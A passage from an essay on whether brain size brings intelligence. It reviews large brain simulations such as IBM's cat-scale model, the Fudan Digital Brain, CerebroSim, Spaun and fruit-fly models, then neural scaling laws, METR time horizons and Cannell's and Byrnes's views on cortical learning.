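| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | Simple spiking | 83 to 1,000 | Yes | Spread of activity, rhythms |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 100 trillion | Highly simplified | 1,542 | No | Size and speed |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple spiking | 2,400 | Some could | Limits of software and machine |
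| Fudan Digital Brain, 2022–24 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 65 to 119 | No | Match to brain scans |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed, with branches | about 32 | No | Speed and activity |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | not reported | No | Speed and resting activity |

*Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich as saying that he needed 50 days on 27 processors to simulate one second of a network's activity. *Large brain simulations* notes that he left out the plasticity he had included in smaller models. The synapses would not fit in memory, so his program generated them again at every time step. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which electrodes also record in living brains.

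Even "the size of the human brain" describes his model only loosely. It represented a square of cortex 300 millimetres on each side, which at 100,000 neurons per square millimetre would have about 9 billion neurons, not 100 billion.

Which simulation is the largest depends on whether you count neurons or synapses. IBM's 2012 network had the most neurons but fewer than 200 synapses per neuron, compared with nearly 10,000 in Izhikevich's. Engadget's *IBM supercomputer simulates 530 billion neurons and a whole lot of synapses* (2012) notes that IBM did not present the network as a biologically realistic brain. The K computer network, run in Japan, had about 6,000 synapses per neuron. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation* describes it as a test of what the software and machine could handle.

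Simulating neurons in more biological detail leaves less computing power for simulating more of them. The Fugaku team gave its model neurons branches and realistic electrical properties. It used nearly eight times as many computing nodes as CerebroSim to simulate about one ten-thousandth as many neurons, although the two machines have very different nodes.

### The quarrel over a cat's brain

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation that exceeded "the scale of cat cerebral cortex". *Archives for 2009* (Modha, 2009) lists the team's simulations by animal. The team had simulated 40% of a mouse cortex, with 8 million neurons, in December 2006 and a rat-sized cortex four months later. The cat-scale model had 1.6 billion neurons, about 200 times as many as the mouse model three years earlier. The team reached that size partly by accepting slower runs. The mouse and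 rat models ran about 10 times slower than a living brain, and the cat-scale model ran 83 to 1,000 times slower, depending on which of IBM's figures one uses.

IBM counts 1% of a human cortex as 200 million neurons and 2 trillion synapses. By that measure, the cat-scale network was about 8% of a human cortex by neurons and 4% by synapses. Modha's figure of 4.5% is close to the synapse percentage.

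Other announcements made the result sound more impressive. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* called it "near real-time", and Discover's *IBM's billion neuron simulation can match a cat's brainpower* said the simulation had more brainpower than a cat. The Gordon Bell Prize is for high-performance computing, so the judges had not assessed whether the network could think.

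A few days later Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wrote an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer. Markram ran the Blue Brain Project, which was also trying to simulate mammalian brains. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he called the announcement a "scam" and a "PR stunt". According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), his main complaint was that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that let electrical currents into and out of a cell. He also argued that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion such points, and said his own group had run tens of millions of them years earlier as a test.

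The two men meant different things by "scale". Modha meant the number of neurons and synapses, connected according to statistics from real cortex. Journalists who called his model a cat brain were told it was "A cat-SCALE simulation", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). Markram thought a model should be named after an animal only if the model's neurons resembled the animal's. According to Scientific American, Modha's neurons each consisted of a cell body that emitted simplified spikes, while Markram's had reconstructed branches and a wide range of ion channels.

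Markram was right that the public had been misled, but biological detail is no better a measure of ability than neuron count. A network of highly detailed neurons with the wrong connection strengths would not behave like a cat either. Modha had not claimed that his simulation would behave like one. He told reporters that it was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain, and wrote that the simulated cat did not chase the simulated rat.

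IBM's network reproduced some features of living cortex. When the team stimulated it, activity spread in patterns similar to those seen in experiments, and in some runs it alternated between active and quiet periods, as the brain does in sleep. Its synapses could also change, which is unusual among the large simulations. In a film that IBM released, the team gave the network a stimulus in the shape of the company's logo, but Modha warned in the caption that it was not learning the logo. Changeable synapses are therefore not enough, because the right ones have to change in the right direction. Modha conceded that neuroscience had no "recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system".

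In the same IEEE Spectrum article, the neuroscientist Richard Granger defended large simulations and added that there "evidently are not severely diminishing returns" to brain size. His evidence was that big-brained mammals can do far more than small-brained ones. IBM's simulations, which ranged from mouse scale to cat scale, can't confirm or refute his claim because none of the networks performed a task on which they could be compared.

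### Two forecasts for 2019

Four months before he attacked IBM, Markram told a TED audience that his team could build a human brain within ten years. When the ten years were up, Orbiter checked and found that he had not succeeded. He had repeated the promise for the Human Brain Project, a European programme that began in 2013 with him as a director. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and eventually received €607 million.

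In 2014, nearly 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter questioning the Human Brain Project's science. A mediation committee then called for a complete overhaul, according to Nautilus' *The big problem with big science ventures*. In 2015, Markram and his colleagues published their most detailed reconstruction, a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human cortex has roughly half a million times as many. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain, although Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* credits it with more progress in brain modelling than some critics had expected.

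IBM's forecast for 2019 was more modest. Modha expected that a computer with 4 petabytes of memory, performing a billion billion operations per second, might then run a human-sized cortex at close to the speed of a living one. This was also too optimistic, but much closer to what happened. Human-sized networks of simple neurons arrived a few years later and ran at least 65 times slower than a living cortex. IBM had extrapolated the growth of supercomputers, which was fairly regular, while Markram's forecast also depended on biological data and an understanding of the brain arriving on schedule.

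### A human-sized network matched to brain scans

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, tried to make a network the size of a human brain behave like a particular person's brain. They worked from MRI scans of one of the researchers. They set the number of neurons in each voxel, a small cube of the scan, from the amount of grey matter there, and used a scan of the white matter to set how likely any two voxels were to connect.

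They then fitted the network to data from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as tissue becomes more or less active. The program repeatedly adjusted the synapse strengths so that the simulated signal followed the real one, much as forecasters correct weather models when new measurements arrive. While the researcher was resting, the real and simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.93. That figure is less impressive because the program had used the real signal to adjust the model.

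In a harder task, the researcher looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. Lu and colleagues worked out the model's input from the scan of the researcher's visual cortex, not from the pictures themselves. They fed this input into the matching part of the model and let activity spread. The average correlation between real and simulated signals across the brain was now 0.53. A formula that linked the researcher's brain activity to the ratings could also predict the ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

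So the model carried some useful information from visual cortex to the rest of the brain. A living brain had viewed the picture and also supplied the data for interpreting the result, so the simulation did not show that the model could see or evaluate a picture by itself.

Lu and colleagues fitted their model using a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. They found that much larger networks built from the same fitted values gave highly consistent scan signals. This is expected because a scan signal is an average over all the neurons in a voxel. The full model has roughly 24,000 voxels, so 200 million neurons come to more than 8,000 per voxel, which is plenty for a stable average. Lu and colleagues write that a network's scale affects its performance at rest and in tasks, but by performance they mean how closely its activity resembles a real brain's. A larger network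 could match the scans better without being able to do anything new.

### CerebroSim

In September 2026, a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China described CerebroSim, which has about as many neurons as the Fudan model and twice as many synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, with 11.2 million processor cores. Feng and colleagues also used scans to decide where to put neurons and which regions to connect. The individual synapse strengths are random and never change, so the simulation is mainly a computing achievement.

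The main difficulty is that neurons send so many tiny messages. The program divides the brain among nearly 300,000 processes, and each sends spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. The average message is only 357 bytes, while the machine's network works best with packets of around 8,000 bytes. If the messages were sent separately, they would use about 4% of the network's capacity, so CerebroSim bundles messages that are going the same way. In the model, a spike takes an average of 76 time steps to reach its target, so the computer can send it early and keep calculating while the message is in transit. These changes made the whole program between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication software.

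Feng and colleagues also reduced the memory needed for synapses. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original. It fell to 22% when the program stopped storing synapses and regenerated them from a random-number recipe whenever a neuron fired, much as Izhikevich's program had done 21 years earlier. The recipe always produces the same synapse, so it works only if synapses never change. A network that learned would have to store the changes. Storage isn't the main obstacle to learning on this machine, though, because one four-byte strength for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 400 terabytes, and the nodes have more than 10,000 terabytes in total.

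The program sustained 24 million billion operations per second, only about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum. Simulations of spiking networks spend much of their time fetching and moving data, so a computer's theoretical maximum speed is a poor guide to how fast it can simulate a brain. The main stage of calculation took about 48 minutes per run. Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so nobody can compare CerebroSim's speed with that of a living brain or the Fudan model.

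The researchers ran a quarter of the brain, half of it and all of it, each on several numbers of nodes. For the half-brain, eight times as many nodes made the program only 5.7 times as fast, because the calculations no longer took long enough to overlap fully with the communication between nodes. In another series, they enlarged the model and the machine together by a factor of 128. They compared running times because they were testing computing efficiency. If they had also tested the model's ability, this series would have been close to an ideal experiment on how ability changes with size, since the design stayed the same throughout.

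Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the region that handles touch, about one in every 15 million neurons in the network. They set up one version of the model to represent a healthy brain at rest and another to represent epilepsy. In the epileptic version, excitatory neurons fired in more irregular clusters. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and real brain scans, and hope better models of blood flow will reduce it.

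### Smaller models that can do something

Spaun, the best-known brain model that performs tasks, has only 2.5 million neurons. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada described it in *Science* in 2012. Its input is images of 28 by 28 pixels, and it writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can copy a handwritten digit, remember a list, count, answer questions about a list and complete a simple pattern like those in IQ tests. It can also learn by trial and error which of several options brings the most reward.

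Spaun uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as CerebroSim does, but its connections get their strengths differently. Eliasmith's team first decided what each group of neurons should represent, such as a position in a list, and what each connection should compute, such as combining a digit with its position. A computer then solved for the synapse strengths that best approximated each computation. The digit-recognition part instead learned from examples. Almost all of Spaun's abilities were therefore in place before the simulation started.

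Enlarging Spaun would bring modest gains unless someone also extended its design. In Eliasmith's method, larger groups of neurons represent information more precisely. Random error falls roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many would halve it, which might let Spaun store longer lists. A new skill requires connections that compute something new. A 2018 version with 6.6 million neurons could also follow simple instructions because its designer, Xuan Choo, had added the parts for it.

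Researchers don't have to design a simulated brain's wiring if they can measure wiring that evolved. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum pointed out that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues did roughly that. They built a network of more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons from a map of the fly's brain that other researchers had made from electron microscope images. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the chemical each neuron probably releases determined whether it excited or inhibited its targets. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired. Most of the predictions they checked in living flies were correct.

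Like CerebroSim, Shiu's model has fixed synapses, but CerebroSim has more than 600,000 times as many neurons. So a network can do something useful without plasticity if its connections already suit the task. Shiu's model still does not simulate hunger, for example, and it cannot learn to avoid a food that causes illness.

Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined measured wiring with training. They knew which cells connect in part of the fly's visual system, but not how the cells and synapses behave in detail. They built a network with that wiring and trained the unknown values until it could detect motion. Many of the model cells then responded much as the real ones do, although the training used no recordings of those cells.

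### What a larger run would need

Spaun and the fly models suggest that the human-sized runs lack, among other things, connection strengths drawn from a useful source. Lu and colleagues fitted values for whole populations of neurons, and their full network averaged 3.6 million neurons per voxel. Their white-matter scans did not show which way the fibres carried signals. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* explains that mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible. Ruohan Zhang, a Warwick researcher, thinks the important question is how much of a living brain anyone can observe, not how many cells a computer can simulate.

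A wiring map might not be enough either. Biologists have had one for the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) cites sceptics who point out that there is still no convincing digital worm. The worm's map shows where the synapses are, but not how strong they are or, in many cases, whether they excite or inhibit. The fly models were more successful partly because researchers could infer more of this information.

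Without measured synapse strengths, the network has to learn them. Markram helped discover spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule under which a synapse typically strengthens if the neuron before it fires just ahead of the neuron after it, and weakens if the order is reversed. IBM used such a rule in 2009. The rule depends only on events at one synapse, so it doesn't by itself determine which synapses in a network of a billion neurons must change to produce a behavior such as catching a mouse. A living brain also has reward signals, inborn wiring and carefully timed development, and none of the large simulations combined all of these.

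The network would also need something to learn about. CerebroSim's external input is random background noise. It has no eyes, and no muscles whose movements could change what it senses next.

Finally, even if the Fudan model could learn at the rate of a human brain, simulating 20 years of experience would take at least 1,300 years. At the speed of the K computer run, it would take 48,000 years. An engineer might find a much faster way to teach a simulated cortex, but then the cortex's abilities would be partly due to the teaching method.

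For these reasons, the failure of large simulations to think is only weak evidence against Kurzweil and Hawkins, who both expected an artificial cortex to need an education. It does refute the cruder idea that a network becomes intelligent once it has enough neurons.

### What the large runs are for

IBM wanted its simulations to guide the design of brain-inspired chips. Feng and colleagues hope to use theirs to study epilepsy and neurodegeneration, and perhaps one day to screen drugs. Neither group was trying to build a mind. For the medical work, a network must malfunction the way a diseased brain does, but it does not need to be intelligent.

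Size can be useful here even without learning. Sacha van Albada and colleagues showed in 2015 that shrinking a spiking network often changes how strongly its neurons' activity is correlated, even when the modeller adjusts the synapses to compensate. A reduced model of a seizure could therefore mislead. This is a reason to run a brain model at its natural size, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit from doubling that size. CerebroSim has not yet tested its simulated epileptic brain against a patient's, so it is still some way from being usable by doctors.

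### Training a model on recordings

A newer approach is to train an artificial network directly on brain activity. Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project in November 2026. Its researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That averages about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

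The volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember parts of them and describe what they experienced. The team will record them with two kinds of scanner. A very strong MRI machine locates brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow, while a wearable helmet detects the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but locates them less precisely. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that in November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

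An artificial network will then learn to predict the recordings. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match the recordings from both scanners and the volunteers' behaviour will also reveal finer detail than either scanner can record. This hypothesis is risky because many different patterns of spikes can produce the same scan. The researchers plan to test the model on conditions it has not encountered and to compare it with simpler models. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a precedent in mice, a model of visual cortex that predicts how neurons respond to images. But its makers trained it on recordings of neurons, which are much more detailed than scans taken from outside a human head.

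Some people doubt that the Stanford project is feasible, and some question what scientists would learn from it. Meta, Neuralink and others are also building or have released similar models, hoping they will keep improving with more data, as language models did. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body. A network could predict a person's scans very accurately and still be as hard to understand as the brain.

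The Stanford team plans to measure "scaling curves", which would show how the model's predictions improve as it grows. The spiking simulations never provided such a measurement of returns to size. But the team will score the model on how closely it matches the volunteers' brain activity. A larger model could come closer to a perfect match, but the curves could not show what a cortex larger than the volunteers' could do.

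## What artificial neural networks show about size

Artificial neural networks are the only learning systems whose size researchers have varied over many orders of magnitude while keeping the design and training nearly constant. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models on the same collection of web pages, varying their size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, a factor of about two million.

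Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. If a model always divides its probability equally among seven tokens, including the correct one, its loss is ln 7, or about 1.95. No model can reach zero loss on unfamiliar text, because writers aren't fully predictable.

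### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law as the networks grew, provided they had plenty of data. Each doubling of the parameters reduced the loss by 5%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

At least for predicting text, adding layers helped little more than adding the same number of parameters to existing layers. A network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. These networks seem to have used little of the exponential advantage that depth has in theory, much as Hanin and Rolnick found in far smaller networks.

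Larger networks also reached a given loss after seeing less text. If a larger cortex behaved the same way, it would learn more from the same 20 years of experience.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the network 5.5 times as large and the training data only 1.8 times as large. Several companies then built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

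loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of text. The second term is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99). Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on nearly five times as much data, also did better across a wide range of tests.

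### Doubling the size and nothing else

Doubling N cuts the size term by about a fifth (2^−0.34 ≈ 0.79). For Chinchilla, the size term falls from 0.083 to 0.066. The data term stays at 0.163 and the floor at 1.69, so the total drops from 1.937 to 1.919, or less than 1%. The table shows the same calculation for larger networks, first with Chinchilla's training data and then with data that grows in proportion to size.

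| Size compared with Chinchilla | Loss with the same data | Loss with data in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| Infinite | 1.85 | 1.69 |

By this formula, an infinitely large network with Chinchilla's data would do no better than a network four times Chinchilla's size with four times the data.

The constants themselves were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponents had made the published formula worse still. Their own fit was

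loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With the revised constants, doubling a network's size still cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by about a fifth. An infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's data would match one about eight times Chinchilla's size trained on eight times the data, so extra size alone helps somewhat more than the 2022 constants imply.

Researchers have since found fault with the formula as well as the constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible methods fit Hoffmann's data considerably better. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the computation used to fit it. The constants also depend on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) lists a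 floor of 1.86 for one fit to Wikipedia and 1.37 for one fit to Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories.

The most useful correction for a larger cortex concerns the plus sign between the two terms, which implies that size and data help independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they don't. Increasing both lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains added together. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power:

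loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

In their own training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. Those models had at most 11 billion parameters, so the lower rows of the table, which extend to sizes thousands of times larger, are only rough illustrations. But in all of these fits, each added parameter reduces the loss by less as size grows.

### When the data runs out

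Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argue that a larger network can do worse than a smaller one, which the formulas above don't allow. A large network trained on few examples may memorise their peculiarities instead of learning what they have in common. Bryant and Liu add a term for this overfitting that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of different examples. If the examples stay the same, the lowest loss reachable with any amount of training first falls as the network grows, then levels out and rises.

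They tested this on several kinds of network. In one experiment, small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, and the best size was around 250,000 parameters. In 16 of 18 tests of how well formulas predicted larger runs, their formula had the lowest typical error.

Overfitting may matter less for very large datasets. Mumford calls it a miracle that networks with huge numbers of weights so rarely overfit, and Kaplan and colleagues saw little sign of overfitting in their language models. The network size at which overfitting begins to do harm depends on the amount of data, and most language models have probably stayed below that size.

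Bryant and Liu also count repeated examples separately from new ones. Repetition gives a network more practice, but it doesn't reduce the overfitting term. If a cortex followed their formula, the repeated reading that Kurzweil proposed would help at first, but a much larger cortex would need new documents.

### From lower error to greater ability

People who expect size to add a lot of intelligence can reply that a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability. Most tokens are easy to predict, and almost any language model can complete "the United States of". Most of the remaining improvement comes from harder tokens, such as the result of a calculation, which may determine whether an answer is useful.

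Long tasks magnify small improvements further. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, that rises to 138 steps. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to Hoffmann's size term, doubling the network would lengthen the tasks it could complete by about 27%, and a network ten times as large could complete tasks 2.2 times as long. These gains are far larger than the drop in loss, but they also diminish, because they follow a power law with an exponent of 0.34. Nobody has shown that errors per step follow the size term, and a system that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better than this simple model.

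METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

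In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks include some that would take people much longer and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

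The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

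### Returns on computation

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared the time horizon of OpenAI's models with the company's total research computation from 2018 to 2025. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, so the horizon was roughly a power law in computation, with an exponent close to 1.

Some of that growth came from better algorithms, though. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved enough each year to do the work of 3.5 times as much computation. They used METR's older doubling time of seven months, at which the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. If computation also grew 3.3-fold, the two improvements together were worth about 11.5 times as much computation a year, and the exponent is

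ln 3.3 / ln 11.5 ≈ 0.49

If algorithms stayed the same, doubling the horizon would therefore take about four times as much computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so four times as much could train a network twice as large on twice as much data. The horizon would then grow roughly in proportion to the network's size, but only if the data grew too.

Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used much the same methods for every size. They estimated most of the horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Horizon rose roughly as a power law with training computation over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off among the largest models. The three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all had the same training text, and the levelling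 off shrank when Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula to adjust for this. The Llama models are perhaps the closest available comparison to enlarging a cortex without giving it more to learn from, and they suggest that returns diminish.

With exponential returns, the horizon would double with each fixed addition of computation. If computation grew 3.3-fold a year, doublings would then become 3.3 times as frequent each year. Growth has sped up much less than that. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so doublings became only about 1.4 times as frequent.

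### Gains that did not come from size

The acceleration probably comes more from training methods than from larger networks. According to ryan_greenblatt, several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps by August 2025, even though developers had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

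Models also improved when they did more computation for each answer. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt each. When the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts with the same network, the score rose to 83%. A simulated cortex could likewise spend longer on a problem without more neurons.

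More and better training data has let small networks catch up with older, larger ones. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored about 69% with 3.8 billion parameters, roughly an eighteenth as many. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens of carefully filtered and machine-written text, or nearly 900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Judging by parameter count alone, one would have expected Chinchilla to score much higher. MMLU covers only some abilities, however, and larger models usually know more obscure facts.

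AI systems now do some AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they speed up the company's work. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR's conclusion is right, Whitfill and colleagues' model, which treats computation as the only limit on better algorithms, is out of date. The conclusion is also evidence that the first capable systems can speed up progress by finding better designs, without being enlarged.

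The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in unfamiliar environments whose rules they have to work out. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. That gap of almost 30 points came from the software around the network, not from its size. The leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, so nobody outside can say how much of the rise from under 1% to 70.3% came from larger networks.

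Ability has also improved unevenly. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. In METR's new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the tests useful.

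A single curve of ability against size would hide the differences between abilities. A system can be far better than people at mathematics that can be checked but worse at interpreting a picture, and which abilities improve depends partly on what its developers train it to do.

### Cannell: size times training

The main doubt about using artificial networks as evidence is that a cortex may learn by different rules. Jacob Cannell, however, thinks that brains and artificial networks follow the same curve, in which ability depends on the total computation a system performs while it learns (its computation per second multiplied by its training time). He assumes that the system's capacity and its data grow roughly in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for language models.

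Cannell estimated the learning computation of 17 brains, parts of brains and artificial networks. His estimates are 10¹⁷ operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla and 10²⁵ for a human. The order is plausible, and learning computation explains why a large brain with a short or dull upbringing might not be very intelligent. He also lists the computers that used to secure the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had performed about 5,000 times as many operations as he estimates for a human brain. They learned nothing and had no abilities, much like the untrained simulations of a whole brain.

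Cannell's evidence supports a ranking by learning computation, but not his stronger claim that ability is proportional to it. The animals on his list are so different that many other measures would put them in nearly the same order. Total computation also doesn't account for how good the learning algorithm is. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, three years of progress reduce the computation needed for a given result about 43-fold, which is more than the gap between Chinchilla and the human brain in his table.

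Even if Cannell is right, a larger cortex would need more experience to learn from. Doubling its size without adding experience would double the computation used for learning, but its data would no longer keep up with its capacity. To keep the two in proportion, a cortex ten times human size would need the equivalent of 200 years of experience instead of 20. With fast enough hardware, it could get through that experience faster than a person could, but someone would have to supply 200 years' worth of learning material.

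People may already be short of data by the standards of language models. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and 20 years is about 630 million seconds, so a 20-year-old has roughly 160,000 synapses for every second of experience. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a second of sight and sound contains much more information than a token. But if the cortex followed Hoffmann's formula, extra synapses might help a person much less than extra experience.

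### Byrnes: a different way of learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, doubts that language models are a good guide to the cortex. He thinks the cortex uses a distinct and much more efficient learning method that AI researchers have not yet found. People need far less language than these models do, which is evidence that the cortex learns more efficiently. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla's training text contained about a trillion, or 10,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference in method, however, because children also learn from sight, touch and their own movements, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning.

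Byrnes also points out that children can create things nobody has taught them. Deaf children in Nicaragua, brought together in new schools from the late 1970s, developed a sign language with its own grammar. He thinks a computer running the right cortical algorithm could do something similar. It would need a great many copies of the local circuit, suitable initial connections between regions, and signals from deeper parts of the brain that mark some inputs, such as human voices, as important.

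A critic objected that the right algorithm could still produce nothing interesting in a poor environment, since even the brightest children learn a great deal by imitating others and no known genius grew up without human contact. Byrnes accepts that a programmer would have to provide an environment but doesn't expect this to be difficult. He suggests a virtual world where the system can move about and stack blocks, along with unrestricted access to the internet, especially its videos.

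Even if Byrnes is right about all of this, a cortex far larger than a human's might not be far more intelligent. A more efficient method might give the same ability with less data at every size, or it might make each doubling of size more valuable. Only the second would change how ability grows with size. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) provides a small precedent for the first. It studied models that fill in a whole passage gradually instead of writing one token after another. For a given amount of computation, these models did best with a smaller network than Hoffmann's formula recommends and 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data, but their exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models. A cortex differs from a language model much more than these two designs differ from each other, so its exponents could still be very different.

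### Structure and scale

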